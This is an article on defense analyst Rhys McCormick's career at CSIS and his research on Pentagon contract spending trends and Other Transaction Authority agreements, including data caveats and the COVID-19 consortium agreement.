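# Rhys McCormick: career and defense-industrial research at CSIS

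## Education, posts at CSIS and colleagues

Rhys McCormick is an American defense analyst who spent at least seven years, from 2014 to 2021, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit policy research organization in Washington. He worked mostly in its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group (DIIG), studying what the US Department of Defense (DoD) buys, how and from whom. His published work there is largely reports based on government spending records, often written with the same two or three co-authors.

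McCormick no longer works at CSIS. The CSIS web page for Sanders and McCormick's *Trends in Department of Defense Other Transaction Authority Usage* lists him as a "Former Fellow". An undated author page on another CSIS site, *Rhys McCormick*, still lists him as a fellow but is evidently out of date. Neither page gives a departure date or a later employer.

### Degrees, internships and titles

McCormick earned a bachelor's degree in security and risk analysis from Pennsylvania State University and later a master's in security studies from Georgetown University. Before joining DIIG, he interned at CSIS's Abshire-Inamori Leadership Academy and at the US Army War College's Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute. CSIS doesn't give years for these degrees or internships, so the dates have to come from the author notes in his publications.

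The earliest of those, *Defense Contracting Trends by Platform Portfolio* (Berteau, McCormick and Sanders, 2014), is a set of annotated charts from April 2014, prepared for a research symposium at the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California. It includes a full paragraph of biography for David Berteau, the senior author, but only the name of McCormick's institution. The methodology notes direct readers' questions to McCormick's email address, which suggests that he knew the data well even then. Berteau and Gregory Sanders gave the talk. Their slides, which have the same title (Berteau, Sanders and McCormick, 2015), are dated May 15, 2015, apparently by mistake, since the symposium program lists the session on May 15, 2014. In 2014 McCormick was also a main author of a book-length CSIS report, *U.S. Department of Defense contract spending and the industrial base,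 2000-2013* (Ellman, Sanders and McCormick, 2014), with Berteau as project director.

CSIS's *Defense Budget and Acquisition*, a running list of publications, includes a study of fixed-price contracts dated December 16, 2015, with McCormick as one of its six authors. The next month, *Defense Acquisition Trends, 2015* (Ellman, Hunter and colleagues, 2016) described him as a research assistant who was still working on his master's at Georgetown. The report's title page lists him as one of four principal authors and as project codirector with Andrew Hunter, the head of DIIG. Defense News' *Report defense acquisition hits bottom but bounceback will be slow* (2016) also named Hunter and McCormick as the project's leaders. McCormick's job title is a poor measure of his share of the work, since he was codirector while Jesse Ellman, a principal author who was a research associate and had already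 finished a master's at Georgetown, was not.

In July 2017 McCormick and Hunter wrote an opinion article on Army modernization, Defense One's *The US Army’s Next Big 5 Must Be Capabilities, Not New Platforms* (2017). McCormick was a research associate by then, according to his Defense One author page, *Rhys McCormick*, and a summary of the article on the government-contracting news site ExecutiveGov, *CSIS’ Rhys McCormick, Andrew Hunter*.

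McCormick was promoted to fellow some time in the next 21 months. *Defense Acquisition Trends 2019* (McCormick, Sanders and Hunter, 2019), a symposium paper from April 2019, lists him as lead author and a fellow with a completed master's degree. He therefore finished at Georgetown between January 2016 and April 2019, but these notes don't give a more exact date. He was still a fellow in August 2021, when *Trends in Department of Defense Other Transaction Authority (OTA) Usage* (McCormick and Sanders, 2021) appeared. A CSIS page on the same class of agreements now lists him as a former fellow.

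From 2016 to 2021, his CSIS biography consistently listed his interests as unmanned systems, trends in federal and defense contracting, and the global defense industrial base, meaning the companies and other organizations that develop, make and maintain what the military buys. The great majority of the reports that include this biography are about contracting.

### DIIG and the people who ran it

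DIIG's main product was a yearly series analyzing contract records. The series drew on a database that the group built and maintained. By 2019, according to McCormick and colleagues, the database covered 1990 to 2018 and combined the government's electronic contract records with data from the DD350, an older Pentagon reporting form.

The team found it hard to reconcile the electronic records with the DD350 totals, and sometimes failed. For 1990 to 1994, the electronic records were about $20 billion a year below the DD350 totals, or roughly a sixth of all DoD contract spending in those years. In the 2016 report, Ellman and colleagues traced the gap to large contracts that were either missing from the electronic system or recorded at a fraction of their value. They raised the problem with DoD officials but found no remedy. They still judged the data good enough for studying trends, which is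 reasonable for the later years but less so for the early 1990s.

Much of the remaining work was clerical. The government's codes identified hundreds of thousands of separate vendors, many of them subsidiaries of the same few corporations. The codes for parent companies reflected only current ownership, so they did not record who had owned a firm in 2000 if it had changed hands since. DIIG's staff therefore assigned the larger vendors to their parents by hand, year by year, and supplemented this with automated matching of company names. They also searched company websites, news articles and financial filings for vendors' revenues, because a firm with more than $3 billion a year counted as large. The Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research program paid for some of the group's studies. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the recommendations in the reports are their authors' own.

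Berteau was the senior figure when McCormick's name first appeared. He directed the CSIS International Security Program and had earlier served in DoD under four secretaries of defense, including four years as the second-ranking official for production and logistics. He later returned to government as an assistant secretary of defense, then moved to the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors. He testified on the council's behalf at a U.S. Senate hearing on defense mobilization. The CSIS program appears as the National Security Program on Industry and Resources in the slides from the 2014 symposium and as DIIG in the January 2016 report.

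Hunter, who directed DIIG for most of McCormick's time there, came to CSIS after two decades in government. According to CSIS's *Andrew Hunter*, he worked for members and committees of the House of Representatives from 1994 to 2011, spending the last six years on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, where his work included acquisition policy and export controls. He was then chief of staff to two successive heads of Pentagon acquisition, Ashton Carter and Frank Kendall. In 2013 he took over the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office that finds quick solutions to urgent requests from forces in the field. He left DoD in November 2014, so McCormick's first CSIS publications predate Hunter's arrival.

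Gregory Sanders was a regular co-author of McCormick's, sharing bylines with him in 2014, 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2021. As deputy director, Sanders managed the team that turned raw contract records into usable data, working in the database system SQL Server and the statistical programming language R. He has degrees in computer science, politics and international studies, and his computing background shows in the group's methods. DIIG posted its lookup tables, the files that sort contract codes into categories, on a public code-sharing site where others could check them. CSIS now lists Sanders, too, as a former deputy director.

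CSIS (2021) announced on November 15 that Cynthia Cook would be the new director of DIIG. Cook had spent 24 years at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, and had run its center on acquisition and technology policy. On July 21, 2025, CSIS (2025) renamed the group the Center for the Industrial Base and appointed Jerry McGinn as its first director under the new name. McGinn had founded a center on government contracting at George Mason University. Before that, he had worked in the Pentagon's industrial base office, where, according to CSIS's *Jerry McGinn*, he directed hundreds of reviews of mergers and acquisitions. CSIS's *Center for the Industrial Base* still lists contracting trends among the center's four main concerns, along with the problems of the industrial base, collaboration between industry and government, and industrial cooperation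 between countries.

### Terms that the reports depend on

Almost every number in McCormick's work is an obligation, which is money the government has legally committed to pay under a contract or agreement. Obligations differ from budget authority, which is Congress's permission to make such commitments, and from the cash the government eventually pays out. In fiscal year (FY) 2018, which began in October 2017, DoD had budget authority of $682 billion and obligated $364.5 billion of it on contracts, according to McCormick and colleagues. Much of the rest went to the department's own costs, such as pay and health care.

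The contract figures come from the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's database of contract actions. Berteau and colleagues described its limits in 2014. Agencies had to report unclassified prime contracts, which the government signs directly with a company, if they were worth $2,500 or more. The database therefore omits secret programs and doesn't list subcontracts separately. If a small firm makes parts for a Lockheed Martin aircraft under a subcontract, the whole sum appears under Lockheed Martin. Agencies also keep correcting old entries, so two reports can give different totals for the same year without either being wrong.

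Inflation is a second reason for such differences. CSIS uses price indexes from the White House budget office to convert its figures into constant dollars, meaning the prices of one chosen year. Contract obligations rose from $291 billion in FY 2015 to $365 billion in FY 2018, both in FY 2019 dollars, so the 25 percent increase is growth beyond inflation. But the chosen year changes between publications. The 2014 paper used 2013 dollars and the 2021 report used FY 2020 dollars, so their figures can't be compared directly.

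For research and development (R&D), the reports follow DoD's own budget codes, which run roughly from the laboratory to the field:

| Code | Stage | Contract obligations, FY 2017 to FY 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | up 11 percent |
| 6.2 | Applied research | down 1 percent |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | $4.3 billion to $4.8 billion |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | $5.3 billion to $6.0 billion |
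| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | $4.33 billion to $4.06 billion |

McCormick and colleagues reported these changes. Another code, 6.7, covers upgrades to systems already in use. For example, a study of how a new alloy behaves under heat would count as 6.1, a trial engine part made from it as 6.4, and the engineering of a complete new aircraft around that engine as 6.5. Analysts can use the codes to examine whether DoD is still designing new weapons or only experimenting, which they cannot tell from total R&D spending.

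DoD makes some purchases under Other Transaction Authority (OTA), a legal power to make agreements outside most procurement rules, instead of using ordinary contracts. The CSIS reports also use the abbreviation for the agreements themselves. The Congressional Research Service observed in *Acquisition Reform in the FY2016-FY2018 National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs)* that people tend to define an OTA as something other than a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. OTAs appeal mainly because they are exempt from certain procurement laws and regulations. Ordinary contracts come with many standard terms, but officials and companies can negotiate more of the terms of an OTA. McCormick and Sanders noted, however, that OTAs are often restricted to a narrower range of activities, mostly R&D, and require more skill from the officials who design them.

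In FY 2020, DoD put $7.1 billion through a single OTA with a medical defense consortium, a membership body that passes work to its members, as part of the response to COVID-19. In FY 2018, DoD's OTAs had a potential value of $26.8 billion, counting every option the department might take up, but DoD had committed a little over $4 billion in obligations.

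## How the annual defense contract reports worked and what they found

McCormick worked on *Defense Acquisition Trends*, CSIS's yearly account of what DoD buys and from whom, from the 2015 edition to the 2020 one. The 2015 edition described five years of falling contract spending. By the 2020 edition, spending had risen by almost a third from its low point, and that edition focused on whether the new money was buying new kinds of weapons or more of the existing ones.

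### The editions and their authors

The year in an edition's title is not always the year of its newest data:

| Edition | Newest data | McCormick's place |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (January 2016) | FY 2014 | Codirector, one of four principal authors |
| 2016 (March 2017) | FY 2016 | One of seven authors |
| 2017, preliminary paper (March 2018) | FY 2017 | First of three authors |
| 2018 | FY 2017 | First of four authors |
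| 2019 | FY 2018 | Sole author of the CSIS version |
| 2020 | FY 2019 | First author |
| 2021 | FY 2020 | Not an author |

McCormick's share of the 2016 edition is hard to judge. A library catalog credits *Defense Acquisition Trends, 2016* to seven people, listed in mostly alphabetical order (Ellman, Cohen and colleagues, 2017). CSIS's page for the report lists only five, starting with Sanders and Johnson.

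McCormick became first author in March 2018 with *Defense Acquisition Trends 2017* (McCormick, Sanders and Hunter, 2018), a first look at the new records for the Naval Postgraduate School's symposium. The author note describes him as an associate fellow with a master's degree, so he had finished at Georgetown by then. He was also first author of CSIS's *Acquisition Trends 2018*, the summary of a 205-page book. The book's catalog entry (McCormick, 2019, *Acquisition trends, 2018*) lists him as main author. ECS Federal, which sells technology services to the government, helped pay for the book, according to CSIS's page for Sanders, McCormick and Hunter's *Acquisition Trends, 2018*.

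In 2019 CSIS switched from one large year-end report to a series of short papers so that readers would get the findings sooner. McCormick wrote that year's symposium paper with colleagues and is the sole author of the CSIS version. The following year's findings also came out twice, first in a symposium paper by McCormick, Sanders and Hunter (2020) and then in a CSIS version, both titled *Defense Acquisition Trends 2020*.

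Won Joon Jang, a visiting fellow from a South Korean research institute, wrote CSIS's *2021 Defense Acquisition Trends* with Sanders and Alexander Holderness, a research intern.

### From raw records to categories

DIIG's staff began each edition by downloading the FPDS records in bulk from USAspending.gov, the government's public spending website. Later corrections to the records could be large. In 2010, for example, officials changed FY 2007 entries worth more than $100 billion, as Ellman and colleagues noted in the 2015 edition. When revisions noticeably changed an earlier year's total, the team replaced its old figures.

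For the 2015 edition, the staff removed the Defense Commissary Agency, which runs grocery stores for military families, from the data for every year. They did this because the agency had stopped reporting about $5 billion of contracts in FY 2013, and the gap would have looked like a spending cut. They kept the civilian work of the Army Corps of Engineers, but mostly left out contracts that DoD paid for and another agency managed.

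A contract record includes government codes for what was bought, the buyer and the seller. The staff then sorted these with the group's lookup tables, which CSIS invites other researchers to use. Where codes were missing or contradicted each other, the team marked the money as "unlabeled" instead of adding it to an "other" category, so readers could see how much the team could not classify.

The staff then converted the figures into constant dollars, though not always with the White House price indexes. Ellman and colleagues used an economy-wide price index, and the March 2018 paper used Treasury figures. Contract obligations for FY 2017 are $319.8 billion in the 2018 edition and $331.1 billion in the 2019 edition, mostly because the base year changed. Percentage changes are therefore safer to compare across editions than dollar amounts.

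The reports divided contract spending most broadly by "area", meaning products, services, or R&D. They also divided it by component, meaning the Army, Navy, Air Force, and the separate defense agencies. They classified R&D contracts by stage as well, from basic research to upgrades of systems in use. An Army contract for a prototype missile would count as Army spending and as R&D at stage 6.4.

It would also belong to a platform portfolio, the CSIS grouping by kind of system. By 2018 there were eleven of these:

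- aircraft
- ships and submarines
- land vehicles
- ordnance and missiles
- air and missile defense
- space systems
- electronics, communications and sensors
- facilities and construction
- three "other" groups, for products, services and knowledge-based work

The 2015 edition combined missiles and space systems in a single portfolio, while later editions separated them, so its figures for these systems can't be compared directly with later ones.

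CSIS's R&D area differs from DoD's R&D budget. Between FY 2012 and FY 2014, only slightly more than half of the contract money from DoD's research, development, test and evaluation account went to work that CSIS classed as R&D. The rest went to products and services. About 30 percent of R&D contract money came from other accounts.

### What the records miss

Secret contracts are the largest known gap in the data. Ellman and colleagues estimated that they made up perhaps as much as 10 percent of DoD contract spending, concentrated in R&D and in the Air Force. They argued that the omission was consistent from year to year, so trends would still be visible. That argument is reasonable for most of what DoD buys but weak for advanced technology, where secret spending may be growing at a different rate from unclassified spending. Jang, Sanders and Holderness warned in 2021 that classified work,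 especially in space, could be following a very different trend from the public figures.

FPDS lists the Navy as the buyer of every F-35 fighter jet, DoD's largest weapons program, even though the Air Force flies it too. Part of the Navy's growth in these reports is therefore money spent on Air Force planes. The records also don't separate the regular budget from extra wartime funding, so the authors couldn't directly measure how much of a rise or fall came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

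The Congressional Research Service was cautious about FPDS data in *Defense Acquisitions* (2016), using it only for broad trends and rough estimates. Its total for DoD contracts in FY 2015 was $274 billion. The CSIS figure for that year is $282.5 billion in FY 2017 prices, and two years of inflation would account for most of the difference. Because both organizations used the same database, their agreement is evidence that CSIS processed the records sensibly, but it doesn't show that the records are accurate.

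### From cuts to recovery, FY 2009 to FY 2018

Contract obligations peaked at $412 billion in FY 2009 and had fallen 31 percent by FY 2014, according to Ellman and colleagues. The wars were winding down, and Congress had capped the defense budget. R&D contracts fell 43 percent over the same period. Within R&D, system development and demonstration (stage 6.5), the engineering of a complete new weapon, fell the most, by two-thirds. DoD had canceled some programs and moved others into production without starting enough new ones to replace them. Ellman and colleagues called the result a five-year trough in the pipeline of new major weapons.

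Contract spending on basic and applied research together fell by 22 percent, about half the rate for R&D as a whole, and their share of R&D contracts rose from 27 to 38 percent. Policymakers had feared the opposite, that DoD would protect its current weapons at the expense of early research.

Ellman and colleagues correctly expected FY 2015 to be at or near the bottom for contract spending. They wrongly thought it "almost certain" that contracts would recover more slowly than the defense budget, because pay, health care and other internal costs were taking a growing share. Contract obligations rose 7 percent in FY 2016, which the 2016 edition described as far more than predicted, in a passage quoted by Government Executive (2017). The 2018 edition showed contracts up 13 percent in two years and DoD's total funding up 5 percent.

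Most of the new money went to existing weapons. Between FY 2015 and FY 2017, spending on products rose 22 percent, compared with 6 percent for R&D and 5 percent for services. Aircraft contracts grew by 34 percent. Contracts with the five largest defense companies (Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics) grew by a third, and the number of companies with DoD contracts fell by 9 percent.

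Competition fell as well. CSIS counts a contract as effectively competed if DoD opened it to competition and received at least two offers. By that measure, the competed share of contract money averaged 49 percent from FY 2000 to FY 2015 and dropped to 44 percent in FY 2017. Much of the decline occurred because aircraft made up a growing share of the total, and only 14 percent of aircraft money was effectively competed. An aircraft already in production is usually available from only one company, so the figure partly reflects what DoD chose to buy.

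The pattern changed in FY 2018. Total contract obligations rose 10 percent, but McCormick found that obligations for aircraft fell 5 percent and those to the five largest companies fell 1 percent. Obligations for land vehicles, which had been among the hardest hit in the years of cuts, rose 51 percent. Those for air and missile defense rose 53 percent after falling 15 percent the year before.

R&D contracts grew by only 4 percent, and their share of contract spending fell to its lowest this century. The stage figures imply a share of about 7 percent, half the average for the early 2000s. *Acquisition Trends Under the National Defense Strategy* (2019), from the trade group National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), presented the finding to industry as evidence that the administration had not yet funded its promises to modernize.

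### The 2020 edition

Contract obligations rose 4 percent, from $365.4 billion in FY 2018 to $381.2 billion in FY 2019, and were 31 percent above their FY 2015 level. The 2019 edition had put the FY 2018 total at $364.5 billion. The Army, Air Force and aircraft totals for FY 2018 also rose by about a quarter of one percent between the two editions. Because the increases were so even, they probably came from a revised price index rather than newly discovered contracts.

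Contracts now accounted for 55 percent of DoD's total funding, the third-highest share in 20 years. CSIS expected that share to be very hard to maintain because the budget was flattening. A year later, the share was nearly 58 percent, the highest in two decades. This was the second time CSIS had underestimated how much of the budget would go to contracts.

FY 2019 was also the first full year that DoD had both planned and carried out under the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which shifted the department's attention from counterterrorism to competition with China and Russia. The strategy's priorities for modernization included nuclear forces, space, cyberspace, air and missile defense, and the communications and sensor systems that the military groups together as C4ISR. Three of these roughly match a CSIS portfolio, and their results were mixed:

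- Space systems rose 20 percent to $7.3 billion, but remained below their level before the budget cuts.
- Electronics, communications and sensors rose 5 percent to $54.7 billion, about the same rate as contracts overall.
- Air and missile defense fell 18 percent to $11.3 billion.

In the 2019 edition, McCormick had predicted growth in both space and missile defense, and he was right about one of them. But missile defense had swung up and down every year since FY 2015, and it rose 29 percent in FY 2020. Single-year changes in a portfolio of that size are poor evidence of a policy, since one large contract signed a few months early or late can reverse them. Ordnance and missiles grew more steadily, rising 15 percent in FY 2019 and 79 percent over four years, more than any other portfolio, though Jang, Sanders and Holderness later attributed an important part of the long rise to sales to foreign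 governments.

The division by research stage is more informative:

| Stage | FY 2018 | FY 2019 | Change since FY 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | $3.77 billion | $3.95 billion | up 18 percent |
| 6.2 Applied research | $7.02 billion | $7.78 billion | up 18 percent |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | $4.80 billion | $6.05 billion | up 44 percent |
| 6.4 Component development and prototypes | $6.03 billion | $7.27 billion | up 73 percent |
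| 6.5 System development and demonstration | about $4.1 billion | about $4.1 billion | down 10 percent |
| 6.7 Operational systems development | about $0.7 billion | about $0.7 billion | down 34 percent |

The report concluded that the early and middle stages had recovered from their low point but the later ones had not. The six stages total almost $30 billion, still far below the FY 2009 R&D contract total of $46.4 billion, which would be even larger in FY 2019 prices. Stage 6.5 had historically received about 27 percent of R&D contract money but now received about 14 percent.

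DoD was paying for many more prototypes but no more of the engineering that normally turns a prototype into a weapon ready for production. New weapons may have been on their way, with spending on the later stages still to catch up. Or DoD may have begun to skip stage 6.5, particularly since it was moving prototype work into OTAs, which these contract totals leave out. The authors raised the second possibility, but the contract data could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

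Among the military services, the Navy's contracts grew 9 percent to $120.1 billion, the Air Force's 4 percent to $75.7 billion and the Army's 1 percent to $94.8 billion. The Army's contracts had also grown the least since FY 2015, at 23 percent. The F-35 records make the gap between the Navy and the Air Force less meaningful than it appears.

The edition's growth rate for services can't be right, because it would mean an increase larger than the whole $15.8 billion rise in contracts, even though products and R&D were growing too. McCormick and Sanders gave the same rate in the April 2020 paper, so the error was there from the start. The R&D rate of 13 percent agrees with the stage figures. The 2019 edition has a similar error in its conclusion, which gives the one-year growth of ordnance and missiles as 51 percent, while the dollar amounts in the body support 17 percent. These mistakes don't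 affect the main findings, but they are a reason to check percentages against the dollar amounts before quoting them.

### Emerging technology and artificial intelligence

In 2019 McCormick found no significant shift in DoD's spending toward the technologies the National Defense Strategy emphasized. The 2020 edition repeated that judgment about the earlier data but reported the first signs of change in FY 2019, mainly growth in R&D.

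McCormick's evidence for the 2019 finding was indirect. He looked at whether R&D was growing faster than products and services, and at which portfolios were growing. The test was also early, because the 2019 edition covered the year the strategy came out, and previous CSIS research had found that policy changes often take two years to appear in contract data. FY 2020 was therefore a fairer test, but its results were not much clearer. Missile defense rose, while space systems and electronics each fell 2 percent. Jang, Sanders and Holderness concluded that the strategy had mostly affected purchases of major aircraft and ships, and only partly the specific technologies it listed. Their conclusion supports McCormick's finding, with the same reservation about secret work.

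None of the eleven portfolios is for artificial intelligence (AI), so they can't be used to calculate a total for it. They also have no category for cyberspace or nuclear weapons. The portfolios sort purchases by the kind of system, and AI can be part of almost any system. Software that picks out vehicles in drone video might count under electronics, aircraft or "other services", depending on how an official coded the contract.

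McCormick and his co-authors wrote about AI as policy in the 2015 edition, which has several pages on the Third Offset Strategy, a DoD effort to keep the US military's technological lead over other great powers. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, had said that three internal studies agreed on one big idea, combining AI and automation with human judgment. The planned uses included learning machines, teams of soldiers and machines in combat, and autonomous weapons. Work expected the FY 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $14 billion for the whole strategy, with no separate figure for AI.

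Ellman and colleagues proposed to judge the strategy by whether its funding was large and sustained, whether the armed forces changed how they organized and fought, and whether DoD updated its priorities as conditions changed. They wrote that investments "at the margins" would signal failure. Contract data could not cleanly test the funding, because no portfolio followed the original set of technologies from year to year. By 2018 the strategy's name had fallen out of favor, and a new administration had added hypersonic weapons and secure microelectronics to the list of priorities.

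The 2015 edition also studied new technology by looking at the companies that sell it. It traced defense contracts back to 1990 for companies that had ranked in the top 30 between 2012 and 2014 on a published list of Silicon Valley's 150 largest publicly traded companies. A few, such as Hewlett Packard, were steady suppliers, while a changing group of smaller firms won contracts one year and none the next. The report took this as evidence that staying in the defense market was as much of an obstacle as entering it. The sample excluded privately held start-ups, though, which were among the companies DoD most wanted to attract.

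Brookings Institution researchers Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) used a more direct method in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. They searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, with $7.2 billion in obligations and a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which DoD accounted for 98.9 percent. A word search can find AI in any portfolio, but it misses contracts whose descriptions don't use the term and may count the full value of a contract in which AI is a small part. The $91.8 billion also depends on options that DoD may never use. The $7.2 billion is closer to the obligations that McCormick counted, although it covers the whole federal government and about two and a half years.

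## Research on agreements outside the normal contract rules

The contract totals in McCormick's annual reports leave out other transaction authority agreements (OTAs). This omission mattered little in FY 2015, when DoD obligated $0.76 billion through OTAs, but those obligations had reached $16.2 billion by FY 2020. McCormick followed this growth in a December 2020 CSIS brief, *Department of Defense Other Transaction Authority Trends*; a preliminary symposium paper in May 2021; and an August 2021 report with Sanders. The August report attributed most of the FY 2020 increase to DoD's COVID-19 agreement with a medical consortium.

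### How Congress widened the authority

Congress first authorized other transaction agreements (OTAs) in 1958, in the law that founded NASA. In 1989 it gave a version of this authority to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Department of Defense (DoD) office for high-risk research, and in 1993 it let DARPA use OTAs for weapons prototypes. The military services got the same power in 1996. Congress remained wary, according to the Congressional Research Service's February 2019 report *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, and in the late 1990s House and Senate negotiators wrote that DoD should use prototype OTAs only in "exceptional cases".

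The Army then used an OTA for a $20.9 billion agreement on the Future Combat System, a planned family of networked vehicles. Senator John McCain accused the Army of avoiding laws that Congress had passed to protect taxpayers, and Congress ordered the Army to switch to an ordinary contract. McCormick argued in CSIS's December brief that the OTA had not caused the program's later failure, but that the backlash had made officials reluctant to use OTAs for years.

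Section 812 of the defense authorization act for FY 2015, one of two laws that changed this, widened the definition of a prototype project. Until then the prototype had to relate to weapons, but afterwards it could be anything directly relevant to "enhancing the mission effectiveness of military personnel". *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes a computer system for background investigations that DoD began under a prototype OTA in 2018 and that would have been hard to fit under the old wording.

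Section 815 of the FY 2016 act made the prototype authority permanent, changed the definition of a nontraditional contractor and eased the rules for moving into production. All three CSIS papers wrongly place section 815 in the FY 2015 act, and a timeline in the August report wrongly lists it as section 814 of the FY 2016 act. The FY 2016 act's table of contents, reproduced by the contracting website Wifcon, shows that section 814 covers supplies for experiments and section 815 covers other transactions. The Congressional Research Service's legislative history matches this.

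DoD can use a prototype OTA only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- At least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent.
- All significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Parties outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify it.

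A nontraditional contractor is one that has gone at least a year without working on a DoD contract or subcontract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. Size and age are not criteria, so a very large software company can qualify as easily as a start-up.

### From prototype to production, often through a consortium

Much of an OTA's appeal is the production work that can follow it. If DoD awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, DoD can give the same company the production work without another competition, under either a production OTA or an ordinary contract. Production awards can be far larger than prototype awards. Microsoft's production OTA for an augmented-reality headset for soldiers was originally worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, according to GAO.

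DoD often signs the agreement with a consortium instead of a single company. A management organization, typically a nonprofit, sends DoD's requests to the members, who may number more than 1,000. Members submit proposals, and the money for the chosen projects passes through the organization. The Congressional Research Service found analysts divided over the effect on competition. Critics said only members could bid, while supporters said more companies heard about the work and competed for it.

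McCormick and Sanders found that ten consortia received 66 percent of all OTA money from FY 2015 to FY 2020. Most of the agreements behind these totals came from the Army's contracting office at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, which accounted for 60 percent of DoD's OTA obligations over the six years. The Army as a whole accounted for 76 percent.

### The case for a new way of funding research

The December brief examined whether DoD was adopting a new "paradigm" for R&D, with OTAs replacing contracts in the middle and later stages of weapons development. The broad evidence for such a shift was strong. OTAs rose from 3 percent of DoD's combined R&D contracts and OTAs in FY 2015 to 18 percent in FY 2019, and 63 percent of OTA money over those years went to component development and prototypes (stage 6.4).

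The evidence on individual stages was weaker, partly because of two apparent errors that make the shift to OTAs look more complete than it was. For system development and demonstration (stage 6.5), CSIS compared $0.78 billion of OTAs in FY 2019 with $0.73 billion of contracts, which implied that OTAs had already overtaken contracts. But stage 6.5 contracts were about $4.1 billion that year, and the $0.73 billion figure matches stage 6.7. The brief also said that stage 6.4 contracts had grown 21 percent since FY 2015, but that was the increase for FY 2019 alone, and the growth since FY 2015 was 73 percent.

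OTAs probably did replace some contracts. Stage 6.5 contract spending had fallen by roughly half a billion dollars since FY 2015, less than the OTA spending that appeared at that stage. But that OTA spending dropped 37 percent in FY 2020, to $0.5 billion, so the evidence for replacement at that stage comes largely from one year.

The May and August 2021 papers extended the data to FY 2020. Both reported that OTA obligations had grown by 2,030 percent in five years and that, over the whole period, 89 percent of the money went to R&D, 8 percent to products and 3 percent to services. The starting point for that growth rate is uncertain because the December brief gave FY 2015 obligations as $0.95 billion in one passage and $0.7 billion in another.

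Such differences are likely because FPDS has two fields for the year of an OTA, and the Congressional Research Service found mismatches between them. New prototype agreements for 2016 came to $399.5 million by one field and $179.7 million by the other. One Air Force agreement signed in February 2016 appeared as an obligation for FY 2020, which had not yet begun when the analysts checked.

The reported share of OTA money that DoD awarded after competition also rose, from 10 percent in FY 2015 to 76 percent in FY 2019 and 92 percent in FY 2020. This measure is looser than the two-offer rule in the annual contract reports. McCormick and Sanders acknowledged that the OTA records don't show how many offers DoD received or whether only the members of one consortium could compete.

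The low starting point may also be misleading. The Congressional Research Service counted agreements instead of dollars and found that DoD had competed about 89 percent of new prototype agreements from FY 2013 to FY 2017. A few large, older agreements probably explain why the competed share of dollars was so much lower.

### The COVID-19 agreement

The May paper showed that spending under one product code, for advanced development of miscellaneous defense R&D services, jumped from $0.14 billion to $7.2 billion in FY 2020, but it didn't explain why.

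By August, McCormick and Sanders had traced $7.1 billion to one OTA with the Medical Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Defense Consortium. The four largest transactions came to nearly $6.8 billion, and the record for each mentioned the COVID-19 response. Removing this agreement changes most of the year's results:

| Measure, FY 2020 | As reported | Without the agreement |
|---|---|---|
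| OTA obligations | $16.2 billion | about $9.1 billion |
| Growth over FY 2019 ($7.6 billion) | 113 percent | about 20 percent |
| Army share | 82 percent | about 67 percent |
| Growth in advanced technology development (6.3) | 1,196 percent | roughly 50 percent |

The Army's adjusted share is the same as in FY 2019, so the pandemic accounts for all of its apparent gain. The same adjustment would lower the reported competition rate from 92 percent to about 86 percent. The Army's uncompeted OTAs totaled only about $0.9 billion, so the records must show nearly all of the $7.1 billion as competed.

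Even 20 percent may be too high. The office that manages DoD's medical countermeasures funded $7.7 billion of OTAs in FY 2020. If all of that was pandemic spending, the rest of DoD's OTAs grew by about 12 percent.

The agreement paid for developing vaccines and for mass-producing vaccines and treatments, but in the data it had a single product code and counted as a prototype agreement. The cost of manufacturing doses therefore appeared as R&D at stage 6.3, and anyone relying on the totals would have concluded that DoD had greatly increased its work on early military technology. Production agreements appeared to make up only 2 percent of OTA spending.

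GAO later described a feature of FPDS that probably contributed. Under some consortium agreements, officials add each new project as a change to the original award, and the system copies the original entries into every change, so new work can be recorded under an old description. McCormick and Sanders asked for more transparency because they expected the agreement to influence how DoD used OTAs after the pandemic, but the public data couldn't show how much of the money had gone to research and how much to manufacturing.

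In June 2022 the government partly fixed the problem by adding fields to FPDS for the consortium members doing the work. GAO checked 2,431 records from FY 2023 and FY 2024 and found that 84 percent identified the members correctly. The rest listed only the management organization.

### Who received the money

The December brief reported that 96 percent of OTA money in FY 2015 went to awards with "nontraditional significant participation". The share fell to 86 percent in FY 2019 and averaged 88 percent over the six years to FY 2020. The data don't support Breaking Defense's (2020) interpretation of the label, which was that most OTA contracts went to nontraditional vendors, "from startups to universities".

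The label shows which legal condition DoD relied on, and it applies to the whole value of an award. Suppose a large defense company receives $100 million for a laser weapon and pays a specialist firm $5 million for lenses that the design depends on. Supplying a key technology can count as significant participation, so the full $100 million may carry the label. Traditional contractors have a good reason to find such a partner, because without one they would generally have to pay a third of the cost.

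Analytic Services was the largest recipient from FY 2015 to FY 2020, at $16.3 billion. McCormick and Sanders classed it as a consortium, and they couldn't tell from their figures how much of that money reached small firms.

In four consortia that GAO examined, nontraditional contractors led about 50 to 60 percent of projects from FY 2021 to FY 2023 but participated significantly in nearly all of them. Across DoD, about 94 percent of OTA money from FY 2021 to FY 2024, or $59 billion, went to agreements labeled as having significant nontraditional participation, but DoD didn't know how much of that money nontraditional contractors had received. Those contractors included Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca, which each received at least $1.5 billion.

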